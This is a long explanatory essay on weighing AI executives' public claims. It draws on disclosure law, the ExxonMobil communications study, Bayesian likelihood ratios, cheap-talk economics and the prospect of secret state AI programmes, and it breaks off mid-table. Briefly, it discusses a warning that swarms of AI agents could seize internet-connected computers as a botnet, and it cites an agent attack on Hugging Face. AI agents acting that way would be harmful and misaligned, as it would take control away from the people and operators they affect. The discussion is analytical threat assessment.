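Regulators have had most success against "AI washing", lying about the AI a company already has. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. A year later prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. They alleged that workers in the Philippines had been completing the purchases by hand. Investigators could check these claims by looking at what the software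 did, but they can't check a forecast of superintelligence that way.

SB 53 goes further in one respect, because it also covers statements that don't affect investors. It bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also bars large developers from misrepresenting whether they follow their published safety plans. Each violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, and only California's attorney general can bring a case.

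The ban doesn't cover a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes, but executives who have persuaded themselves of something false would also meet the good-faith requirement, and a court would have to decide whether their belief was reasonable. The ban also depends on the 10²⁶ computing threshold. If the law counts computing in the same way as Anthropic, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it, and a misleading statement about the danger of those models might not break this law. A fine of $1 million is also small for a company of Anthropic's size, though it could lose much more in business if customers left after a public finding that it had misled people about catastrophe.

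### Measuring the gap

In at least one other industry, researchers have measured the difference between what a company knew and what it told the public. For *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (2017), Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, then both at Harvard University, examined 187 documents on climate change from the oil company ExxonMobil. The documents included internal papers, scientific publications and advertisements in the New York Times written to look like opinion pieces. Supran and Oreskes recorded each document's position on whether climate change was real and caused by people.

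"Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications (1977–2014)", published in 2017, found that 80% of the company's internal documents and 83% of its peer-reviewed papers acknowledged that climate change is real and caused by humans. Only 12% of its newspaper advertisements did, while 81% expressed doubt. ExxonMobil told newspaper readers something different from what it told specialists, though it didn't hide its science altogether, since anyone with access to a university library could have read the papers.

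ExxonMobil objected that the study had mixed up two companies. Exxon and Mobil merged only in 1999, and many of the earlier advertisements were Mobil's, while most of the research was Exxon's. That is a fair criticism of treating all 187 documents as one company's, but it doesn't show that the advertisements were accurate.

The same method would suit AI companies. Researchers could compare internal messages, technical papers and executives' speeches on how soon AGI will arrive or how likely a catastrophe is. The method would also detect the opposite gap from Exxon's, which might exist in AI if the public hears more alarming things than the staff tell each other. But somebody first has to obtain the internal documents, and some of Exxon's from the late 1970s didn't become public until 2015.

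Without such documents, researchers can study only what companies make public. In *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk. The sample was the 100 most valuable companies and another 100 chosen at random from the next 900. A language model did the first sorting, and people checked every classification. The study found that 32% of the top 100 acknowledged no AI risk, and estimated that 62% of the top 1,000 acknowledged none.

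The companies that did mention risks mostly chose familiar ones. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, 11 acknowledged that AI might discriminate against people, but only 2 acknowledged that it might act against its makers' intentions. None of the top 100 acknowledged that companies might race to build AI at the expense of safety, although a separate panel of 272 experts rated this among the most severe risks. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was one of the 100. Later that year, Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, backed Amodei's call to slow down.

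A company that doesn't acknowledge a risk isn't necessarily concealing it. Saeri and colleagues point out that a company may manage a risk without mentioning it, or mention one without acting on it. They compared companies' statements with the judgement of outside experts, whereas Supran and Oreskes compared a company's statements with its own private documents. Of the two, only the second comparison can show that a company knew more than it told the public.

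The study also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that matter most here, because the researchers chose companies by stock-market value on 15 December 2025, when neither had listed shares. A repeat of the study could include Anthropic, which has since listed, but not OpenAI until it lists too.

Standard reporting rules would make such comparisons easier and might also change what companies do. When Britain made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors, according to research that Saeri and colleagues cite. Emissions are easier to measure than the risk of losing control of an AI system, but counting incidents and recording how long a company took to report each one would be almost as easy.

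## How much should a listener's belief move?

How much a statement should change a listener's mind depends on how much more likely the speaker was to make it if it was true than if it was false. If an executive would have said the same thing either way, the statement is almost no evidence, even if it is sincere. A damaging admission is strong evidence because an executive is unlikely to make one that is false. Listeners can calculate how far to change their belief using Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability.

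### The likelihood ratio

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that within two years AI will be able to run a company's accounts without help. Statisticians call this starting belief the prior. The head of a frontier company then announces that it will happen. The listener thinks the probability that this executive would say so is 0.9 if the capability is coming and 0.6 if it isn't, since the announcement helps sell the product either way. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5.

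In 1,000 cases like this, the capability is coming in 300, and the executive says so in 270 of them. In the other 700 it isn't coming, but the executive says it is in 420. The executive therefore makes the announcement in 690 cases, and the capability is coming in 270 of those. A listener who hears the announcement should raise their belief from 30% to about 39%.

Working in odds gives the same answer faster. A 30% chance means odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 1.5 gives new odds of about 0.64, and dividing 0.64 by 1.64 converts them to a probability of 39%.

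The table shows the same calculation for three speakers, starting from 30% each time. The inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often executives make announcements like this one when the claim is false.

| Speaker | Says so if true | Says so if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the statement | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive who gains from the claim | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 39% | 10% |
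| Expert with no stake in it | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 66% | 5% |
| Executive whom the claim harms | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 87% | 23% |

An executive whom the claim harms will usually keep quiet even when it is true, so the table gives only a 0.3 chance that they say it. But they would hardly ever say it if it were false, so it is strong evidence when they do.

The last column is for a listener who knows that the speaker had the chance to make the claim and didn't. Silence from the executive who gains from the claim should lower belief by 20 percentage points, more than twice as much as the announcement raises it, because silence is more informative than an announcement when the speaker nearly always has good news.

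A listener doesn't have to decide whether the executive is lying, because the 0.6 covers every reason the executive might make the claim when it is false, including deceit, self-persuasion and honest error. It is the number the listener knows least about. If the executive would make the claim in only 45% of the cases where it is false, belief should rise to 46%. If the executive would make it in 75% of those cases, belief should rise to only 34%. A listener who can't choose between these guesses should keep the whole range of 34% to 46%.

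A listener's prior belief matters as much as who is speaking. A sceptic who gives a claim a 5% chance of being true should move only to 7% on hearing it from the executive whose interests it serves, but to 44% on hearing it from the executive it harms. Two reasonable people can therefore trust a speaker equally and still disagree about the claim afterwards.

### When several executives agree

Suppose the heads of three companies all announce that AI will soon do the accounts. If each reached that view separately, the listener can multiply the odds by 1.5 three times, and belief rises to 59%. If the second and third are only repeating the first, belief stays at the 39% reached after the first announcement.

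In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out that once one speaker has made a claim, a second speaker's agreement adds evidence only if the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. His extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even if the guru is very reliable, the agreement of a thousand such followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. The same is true of followers who repeat the guru's opinions only 80% or 40% of the time, if they do so equally often whether the guru is right or wrong.

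Three executives who had each looked at their own company's results would still be three separate witnesses, though weak ones, even if they shared a motive, because the 0.6 already allows for that motive. Their announcements stop being independent when one event, such as a boom in AI shares, tempts them all at once, or when they all rely on the same published result. A false announcement by one then makes false announcements by the others more likely. If that raised the others' 0.6 to 0.8 and left their 0.9 unchanged, the three announcements together would take belief to 45%.

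A second speaker who starts from the first one's reasons can still add evidence. Goldman gives the example of an expert who hears a colleague's argument, tests it against objections the colleague never considered, and ends up agreeing. Agreement from a rival's chief scientist who has tried to find fault with a result is therefore stronger evidence than a repost from a rival's chief executive.

Repetition by one person adds the least evidence. An executive who makes the same forecast at three conferences has given the listener one piece of evidence, unless something happened in between that might have changed the executive's mind.

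### Cheap talk

So far we have assumed that the executive's habits are fixed. In practice, speakers choose their words knowing that listeners will discount them, and listeners know this. Economists model this problem as cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no direct penalty for the speaker and that nobody can check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model, in which a better-informed speaker sends a message to a listener, who then acts on it.

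Wolitzky (2024) works through the simplest version in *Lecture 4*, notes for MIT students. The truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. It might measure how close a company is to a breakthrough. Only the speaker knows the number. The listener wants to believe the truth, and their loss is the square of any error. The speaker wants the listener to believe a number that is higher than the truth by a fixed amount, the bias. The speaker's loss is the square of the distance between the listener's belief and that target.

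If the listener believed every number they heard, a speaker with a bias of 0.1 who knew the truth was 0.5 would say 0.6. A listener who expected this would subtract 0.1, so the speaker would say 0.7. As each kept adjusting to the other, the numbers would soon mean nothing.

Vaguer messages can be credible even when nobody punishes lying. Suppose the speaker says only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the listener guesses the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. A speaker who knows that the truth is 0.2 wants the listener to believe 0.3. "Below" leaves the listener 0.15 short of that, while "above" overshoots by 0.35, so the speaker truthfully says "below". If the truth is exactly 0.3, the speaker wants a belief of 0.4, which is equally far from both guesses. If the truth is higher than 0.3, the speaker prefers to say "above", which is also true.

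To get the general rule, call the cutoff t and the bias b. The listener's two guesses are t/2 and (1 + t)/2, and the speaker is indifferent when t + b lies halfway between them, so t = 1/2 − 2b. A bias of 0.1 puts the cutoff at 0.3. A bias of 0.25 puts it at 0, which leaves no room for a "below" message, so with a bias of 0.25 or more the speaker can't say anything informative.

A bias of 0.1 doesn't allow three messages, because each range has to be wider than the one below it by four times the bias. Three ranges would need widths of at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to 1.2 and don't fit between 0 and 1. Heller (2026) calculates in *Cheap talk and strategic communication* that a bias of 0.05 allows three messages and a bias of 0.01 allows seven.

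On Heller's figures, even two messages cut the listener's average squared error by 63% at a bias of 0.1, compared with hearing nothing. So a listener who knows that an executive leans towards optimism should still use the forecasts, but treat them as less precise than they sound. The listener might reasonably take "AGI in 2027" to mean "sooner rather than later". "Below 0.3" is also a much narrower range than "above 0.3", so an executive who likes to sound ahead gives the listener more information by admitting to being behind than by claiming again to be ahead.

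The model's conclusions about speakers are less pessimistic than they may seem, but it assumes that the listener knows the size and direction of the speaker's bias. Both are often unclear with AI executives, because the same warning can please one audience and alarm another. The model also assumes that the speaker wants the listener's belief to be only somewhat too high. Wolitzky notes that no message on a single question can be informative if the speaker wants belief to be as high as possible whatever the truth.

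A listener can still believe such a speaker's comparisons. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products who wants only to make a sale, and a buyer who will take at most one. Each product's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and so is the value of buying nothing. The seller has no reason to lie about which product is better, because recommending the worse one makes a sale less likely. Honest advice raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. A customer may therefore learn more when an AI company recommends one of its models over another than when it praises both.

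A listener can sometimes get the truth from two rivals who both know it by asking each of them and threatening something neither wants if their answers conflict. For example, a regulator might threaten to pause two companies' training if their reports on a shared danger disagree. Wolitzky warns that such a threat isn't always realistic, and it would presumably fail if the companies agreed on a story beforehand.

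In laboratory cheap-talk games, people convey less information when their interests diverge, but they usually tell more of the truth than the model predicts. One possible reason is that lying can bring guilt, a damaged reputation or legal penalties. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places real communication between two extremes, one in which people can lie freely and one in which they can withhold facts but never misstate them. Securities law and California's SB 53 penalize some false statements by AI companies, but rarely forecasts.

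### Costly signals and statements against interest

Speakers can also gain credibility by doing something that would be too expensive if they didn't mean it. Heller contrasts cheap talk with the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of education as a signal. Suppose employers pay graduates $50,000 more over a career, and a degree costs an able worker $30,000 in money and effort but costs a less able one $70,000. Only able workers will enrol, so the degree is evidence of ability even if it teaches them nothing. The signal depends on the difference in cost, because if a degree cost everyone $30,000, everyone would get one and employers would learn nothing from it.

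Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested, and Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose his OpenAI equity for refusing to sign its exit agreement. People are unlikely to accept losses this large to make criticisms they don't believe. Their choices are evidence that they were sincere, but a listener still has to ask whether they were in a position to know.

Companies send costly signals too. Anthropic's commitments to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing would be hard to explain if its leaders expected demand for AI to collapse. The commitments support what the leaders say about demand, but they are little evidence about extinction or the date of AGI. Much of the money also comes from investors and customers, so the executives personally have less at stake than the totals suggest.

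A statement against interest is the verbal equivalent of a costly signal. American federal courts normally exclude hearsay (reports of what somebody said outside court), partly because nobody can cross-examine that person. They make an exception for a statement so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would make it only if they believed it.

The U.S. Supreme Court limited this exception in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in the boot of a rental car driven by Reginald Harris. Harris admitted carrying the drugs but told an agent that they belonged to Fredel Williamson. He then refused to testify, so the trial court let the agent repeat what he had said. The Supreme Court held that the exception covered only the remarks that incriminated Harris himself. An admission makes the admitted part more credible, but not the claims that accompany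 it. Justice O'Connor wrote that an effective way to lie is to "mix falsehood with truth". Harris later confessed that he had invented parts of his first account, including a supposed plan to leave the cocaine in a dumpster.

Four of the justices would have gone further and excluded everything Harris said. The police had caught him with the drugs, so admitting involvement did little to worsen his position, and blaming someone more important might have earned him a shorter sentence.

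Both points apply to AI companies. Suppose an executive says that AI is dangerous and that a careful company should therefore build it first. Admitting the danger may be against the company's interest, but it is no reason to believe that the company is careful. An executive who admits to a failure that journalists have already documented loses almost nothing by doing so.

OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss is a good example of a disclosure whose parts deserve different levels of trust. The company's word is better evidence for the slow years than for the recent acceleration, because only the slow years were unflattering. However, readers also have METR's analysis of the figures and need not rely on the company's word alone.

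Warnings of catastrophe are seldom statements against interest, because they can help a company as well as harm it. A listener who applied the ratio of 15 to every alarming statement from a chief executive would soon greatly overestimate the risk.

### When silence is bad news

Cheap talk consists of claims that nobody can check. The analysis changes when a company can prove what it says. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed this situation in 1981, assuming that a speaker could withhold a fact but couldn't misstate it, as when an independent laboratory certifies a test result.

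In a simple model, many AI companies each take a safety test scored from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and each may publish its certified score or keep quiet. If customers assume that the quiet companies average 50, every company that scored above 50 will publish. The quiet ones then average 25, so those above 25 will publish too. The remaining quiet ones average 12.5, and so on. In the end, only companies with the worst score keep quiet, so customers are right to assume that any quiet company has that score.

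Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, pointed out in 1985 that this process stalls if the listener can't tell whether the speaker has the facts. A company that never took the test is as silent as one hiding a terrible score. Suppose half the companies haven't taken the test, can't prove it, and would have scored 50 on average. The process then stops at 41, because companies that scored lower do better by staying silent, since listeners can't tell them from companies with no score. If only one company in ten hasn't taken the test, it stops at 24. The more likely a company is to have the facts, the more its silence should count against it.

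Silence also says less when publishing is expensive, for instance because it would help rivals or criminals.

For years the leading AI companies said little about their pretraining loss, a figure that anyone who trains a model has. They must have known it, but they may have kept quiet for fear of competitors, so outsiders were right not to assume the worst. But a company that says nothing about a rare danger, such as whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon, may simply not have run a good test. If companies had to list the tests they had run, even without the results, outsiders could interpret what they leave out much more easily.

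Listeners often trust silence too much, even when they have good reason to be suspicious. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which one player had private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld closely matched how they expected the other player to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many of the receiving players weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told.

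The public gets little feedback of that kind about AI companies. Listeners may not learn what a company left out for months or years, if they ever do, so they have few chances to correct themselves. An article on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, discussed the experiment and concluded that policymakers should help customers interpret silence.

### Declaring an interest

Making speakers declare their interests can backfire, even though it is meant to help listeners allow for bias. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that advisers gave more biased advice after declaring an interest, and that the people they advised didn't discount it enough.

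In this kind of experiment, one person helps another to guess something, such as the value of a jar of coins or the price of a house. The adviser has better information but earns more if the other person guesses too high. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes two reasons why disclosing this incentive might make the advice worse. Advisers may feel they have done their duty by giving a warning and so allow themselves more bias, which psychologists call moral licensing. They may also exaggerate to offset the discount they expect listeners to apply. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), a follow-up by the original team, examined both mechanisms.

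In the accounting example, a declaration that raised the chance of a false announcement from 0.6 to 0.7 would lower the likelihood ratio from 1.5 to about 1.3. Belief should then rise to 36% instead of 39%. A listener who trusts an executive more for disclosing a shareholding would be adjusting in the wrong direction.

Other things also make it hard for listeners to discount what they hear. Cain and Banker mention research in which a number influenced people's estimates even after they learned it was random. In other experiments, people who heard an adviser declare an interest felt pressure to follow the advice, because rejecting it would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could ignore the advice privately. This pressure is probably stronger for a minister across the table from a chief executive than for someone reading the same words at home.

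In some experiments, declarations reduced bias instead of backfiring. Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt found this when listeners learned how good past advice had been and advisers could build a reputation. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found it when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sunita Sah found it when advisers worked under a professional norm of putting clients first.

Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made lying too easy to spot. Many of Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range and recommended a number outside it, so the feedback showed that they had lied. In Church and Kuang's experiment, every bad adviser was punished once an investor had asked for it. Doctors and financial advisers can usually say that they believed their own advice, and often that is true. Cain is defending his own research, but Church and Kuang had already acknowledged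 that their punishments were unusually reliable.

AI executives fall on both sides of this dispute. Customers soon find out if a company exaggerates what a product can do, so the company's openness about its interests ought to work fairly well alongside their experience. But nobody gets feedback on a forecast of AGI in ten years until it is too late to matter. When a speaker declares an interest in that kind of claim, listeners should lower the likelihood ratio and give the speaker no credit for the disclosure.

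People react to a speaker's interests to some extent. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research in which patients who believed that doctors accept gifts from drug companies trusted doctors less. It also cites a finding that doctors think such gifts have less influence than patients think. An executive's assurance that money hasn't affected their judgement is therefore weak evidence, even if they mean it.

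### Choosing between experts

A listener often has to choose between two apparent experts, such as an executive who expects AGI in two years and a professor who expects it in thirty. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a non-expert can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the two by third parties, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Non-experts can rarely judge technical arguments directly, because they can't tell whether the premises are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. But if they watch a debate in which one expert answers every objection and the other never does, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns against confusing this with fluency, since a good debater or a well-coached witness can sound better informed than they are. Chief executives speak in public so often that their fluency is an especially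 poor guide to what they know.

Agreement from other experts counts to the extent that they formed their views independently. Goldman thinks a non-expert would be wrong to side with creationists against evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists, partly because he believes creationists rely more on a few leaders for their opinions. Likewise, the number of people at an AI company who share its founder's forecast supports that forecast only to the extent that they reached it independently.

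Appraisals include an expert's qualifications and jobs as well as what colleagues say. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, because the people who award a degree check that the student has learned what they believe. Appraisals can't expose a bias that a whole field shares. Researchers who compete for money may all get used to overstating their evidence to outsiders, and each will then vouch for the others. Appraisals from people outside the field help, such as statisticians or security specialists who have examined an AI company's methods.

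Goldman says that if a listener knows only that one of two experts has an interest in the answer, the listener should trust the other. He cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have sponsored research on better drugs, but a reader still learned less from a company's favourable report than from an unfavourable one.

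Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A non-expert can't predict whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Experts who keep getting such predictions right must know something, and other people can recognise this without learning astronomy. Success counts for more when a question has many possible answers, because a lucky guess is less likely. An executive who predicted a test score to within a point a year ahead would deserve more credit than one who predicted that AI would improve.

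Goldman himself has mixed views of these tests, and some philosophers object that it takes expertise to use them well. A listener may not know which objections in a debate were good, or whether two scientists drew on the same source. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, which is where people most want one. The tests are more useful for ruling out a bad reason to believe somebody, such as their fame, than for deciding which of two serious people is right.

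### Weighing one warning

Dario Amodei warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet within 6–12 months. His warning is a good statement to practise on because he has inside knowledge and a great deal at stake.

The claim needs to be more precise before a listener can assign it a probability, because Amodei wrote only "could" and nobody can say exactly what taking over the entire internet would involve. A testable version is that by September 2027, competent outside evaluators will conclude that a swarm of AI agents could seize and hold a large share of the world's internet-connected computers.

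METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, which Amodei cited, belongs in the listener's prior and not in the weight given to his word, because anyone can read it. A listener who raised their estimate because of the attack, and again because Amodei mentioned it, would be counting it twice. Suppose that after reading about the attack, the listener's prior for the tightened claim is 10%.

The remaining evidence is whatever Amodei knows that readers don't, such as how well Anthropic's unreleased models can break into computers. He had self-interested reasons both for and against publishing the essay. The attacking agents belonged to a competitor and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, but the essay also risked frightening customers and angering the president, so it wasn't pure salesmanship. It wasn't a statement against interest either, because he proposed that everyone slow down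 together.

The essay's botnet forecast was mostly what economists call cheap talk, because Amodei would lose little if September 2027 passed without a botnet. So the listener should take "6–12 months" as a sign that he thinks the danger is near, but not rely on the exact window. His forecast about code came true late even at his own company, which is another reason to trust the date less than the direction.

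To the extent that outside evaluators might find something embarrassing, his promise to let them into Anthropic is evidence that he sincerely wants scrutiny. But it has little to do with how soon anyone could build the botnet.

Anthropic presumably tests how well its own models can hack, and certified results would be much better evidence than a chief executive's worry. But if the company doesn't publish alarming details, that is only weak evidence that the results were mild, because it might withhold the most alarming ones to avoid helping criminals.

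Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed his call to slow down, but that doesn't independently confirm the botnet scenario. People can want a slower pace for many reasons, and the three men had already heard his opinion when they replied to his essay. The weakest step in the argument is that agents could spread from one company's servers to millions of different machines. The best independent evidence would come from security researchers who had tested this.

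The listener now estimates how likely Amodei was to write this if the claim is true, and how likely if it is false. If it is true, the probability is perhaps 0.5, because he might well have written this but could have chosen a different danger. If it is false, the probability is perhaps 0.25, because his long-standing fears and mixed interests might still have led him to write it. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which raises belief from 10% to 18%. A more suspicious listener with a ratio of 1.2 would reach 12%, and a more trusting one with a ratio of 3 would reach 25%.

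Those answers are precise enough for many decisions, though they may seem close together for so dramatic a warning. A hospital that a botnet would cripple should repair its weakest systems at any of these figures. A government deciding whether to halt AI development might need to know much more, and would do better to commission the tests than to argue about Amodei's character.

### A short procedure

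The same steps work for most claims by AI executives.

1. Rewrite the claim so that it could turn out to be wrong, with a date if possible.
2. Settle on a prior, using all the evidence you can check, including any that the speaker points to.
3. Name the speaker's interest in this particular claim, and separate the parts that serve it from the parts that harm it.
4. Estimate how likely the speaker was to say this if it is true and if it is false. Multiply the prior odds by the ratio, then try again with a more suspicious guess and a more trusting one.
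5. Add other speakers only for what they found out for themselves.
6. Consider what the speaker could have proved and chose not to.

People who pride themselves on not being fooled tend to make the opposite mistake and discount everything. An executive's claim is evidence that the reverse is true only if the executive is more likely to make it when it is false. That can happen, as when a company denies having money troubles only when it has them, but it usually doesn't. Ignoring the claim altogether means assuming a ratio of exactly 1. In the accounting example, a listener who ignores the self-interested executive stays at 30% when they should have moved to 39%, which is a small error. The error is much larger if they ignore an admission that should have moved them to 87%.

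Blanket distrust can also become self-fulfilling. Crawford and Sobel's model always has a possible outcome, which economists call babbling, where listeners ignore every message. The speaker then has no reason to choose words carefully, so the listeners are right to ignore the messages. If the public dismisses every report of a dangerous AI incident as an advertisement for how powerful the product is, the next company that has an incident will have less reason to report it.

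## Could a state or military be secretly far ahead in AI?

A state could keep a clever AI method secret for years, as Britain and the United States once did with discoveries in cryptography. It is much less likely that any state has secretly built a general AI well ahead of the frontier companies. Staying ahead of them would probably take vast amounts of chips and electricity, as well as large buildings, and outsiders can look for all of these. But a small programme, or one inside a known data centre, could escape notice.

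### Three different claims

People who say the military has secret AI may mean that armed forces use commercial models on classified networks, that they build specialised AI for military tasks, or that some state has a general AI well ahead of anything at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Only the last and strongest claim, if true, would mean that outsiders are badly wrong about how far AI has come.

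Armed forces use commercial models. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported contracts with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records that The Intercept had to sue to obtain. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that by September 2026 the department had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic's models to competitors' (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

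The evidence on specialised military AI is patchier. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A model like that could behave very differently from the public version without being any more capable. Armed forces also have data that companies can't buy. A navy with decades of sonar recordings might well have the world's best model for recognising submarines, but that would be little evidence that its general AI was also ahead.

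There is no public evidence that a state or military is secretly far ahead in AI, and the Pentagon's behaviour counts against it. A military with a better model of its own would have less reason to fight Anthropic over contract terms and then hurry to replace Anthropic's models with OpenAI's and xAI's. The Pentagon's unclassified portal, GenAI.mil, added ChatGPT and Grok only on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems.

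The official blamed missing tools, which makes that comparison less damning. Officials couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil or connect the model to their email. A secret programme would also exclude most officials, so a government might keep buying commercial models for everyone it didn't trust with its best system. The purchases therefore make the strong claim less likely but don't rule it out.

### Secrets that lasted

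James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, suggested in about 1970 that two people might exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Clifford Cocks, a 22-year-old who had joined GCHQ about two months earlier, described a practical method in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973). The receiver picks two large prime numbers and announces their product, N. The sender turns the message into numbers, raises each one to the power N and sends the remainder after dividing by N. Anyone can do this, but only someone who knows the two primes can easily reverse it. The primes are extremely hard to work out from a large N.

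GCHQ didn't reveal the discovery until 1997. *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, a tribute by the US National Security Agency (NSA), credits Ellis with the 1973 method, but the note in Cocks's name is better evidence of who devised it. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis explained that GCHQ kept quiet because cryptography is worth most when adversaries know least about it, whereas most scientists gain by publishing first.

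GCHQ kept its work secret for much longer than it stayed ahead. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, and three other academics found a method very similar to Cocks's in 1977. GCHQ was about six years ahead on the idea and four on the method. It also missed much of the idea's value. Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* points out that digital signatures didn't occur to GCHQ's cryptographers, because armies didn't have the problems that businesses had.

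IBM and the NSA kept a discovery to themselves for longer. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard in the mid-1970s, and it became a US national standard in 1977. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, disclosed that by 1974 the design team knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of breaking codes. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the results. At a crucial step the secret key affects both messages equally, so it cancels out of the comparison, and the attacker can deduce parts of the key from the remaining differences.

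IBM strengthened the standard against this attack but, after discussions with the NSA, didn't explain the design because doing so would have revealed the technique. Academics published the method around 1990, about sixteen years after IBM knew of it. In the meantime, many people wrongly suspected that IBM was silent because the standard had been deliberately weakened. Coppersmith, who had been on the team, wrote that IBM was concealing the standard's strength.

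These cases show that a state can be years ahead in a technical field, and that a company can help it keep the secret. But both were mathematical discoveries that a few people could make without large equipment. Few people outside governments worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, whereas today thousands of researchers at companies and universities are looking for better ways to train AI.

### A lead that did not exist, and a silence that meant something

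Americans in the late 1950s feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles by 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. By September 1961, using photographs from spy satellites, it had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviets actually had about four operational missiles. The forecasters had estimated what Soviet factories could build, but much of the public debate treated this as what they were building. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, had produced some of the highest estimates.

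A state with money, good mathematicians and a motive could start a secret AI programme, but that doesn't show that it has one.

Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, had better evidence. In 1942 he looked through foreign journals for responses to his work on nuclear fission and found that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. He was right, although he couldn't tell from the silence how close they were. The Americans didn't achieve a chain reaction until that December.

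Flyorov's method works only when scientists normally publish. Frontier AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, so a lack of papers on training no longer suggests a government project. If many well-known researchers left their jobs and nobody could find out where they had gone, that would be stronger evidence. But a state might hire people nobody had heard of, as GCHQ did with Cocks.

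The Manhattan Project is the best precedent for keeping a huge project secret. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak, built whole towns and stayed out of public view for about three years. But this was during a world war, before satellites existed, and Soviet spies still infiltrated it.

### What a leading programme would need

A secret programme would have to get its chips from the same few suppliers as everyone else. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory they use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think a covert factory for frontier chips is currently infeasible. They cite data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

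A million chips would be enough for a serious rival to the frontier companies. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with their servers and network, need about 150 megawatts. A million would need about 1,500 megawatts. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists the largest known site, Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as having about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in November. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

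Chip records alone therefore can't exclude a large secret programme, but a site on that scale would be hard to miss. The table, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, shows how the physical signs weaken as sites get smaller. It gives each site's size as the number of H100s with the same computing power.

| Size in H100s | Approximate power | Outward signs | Chance of finding it if nobody disguises it |
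|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 megawatts | A large site with heavy cooling and power equipment | High |
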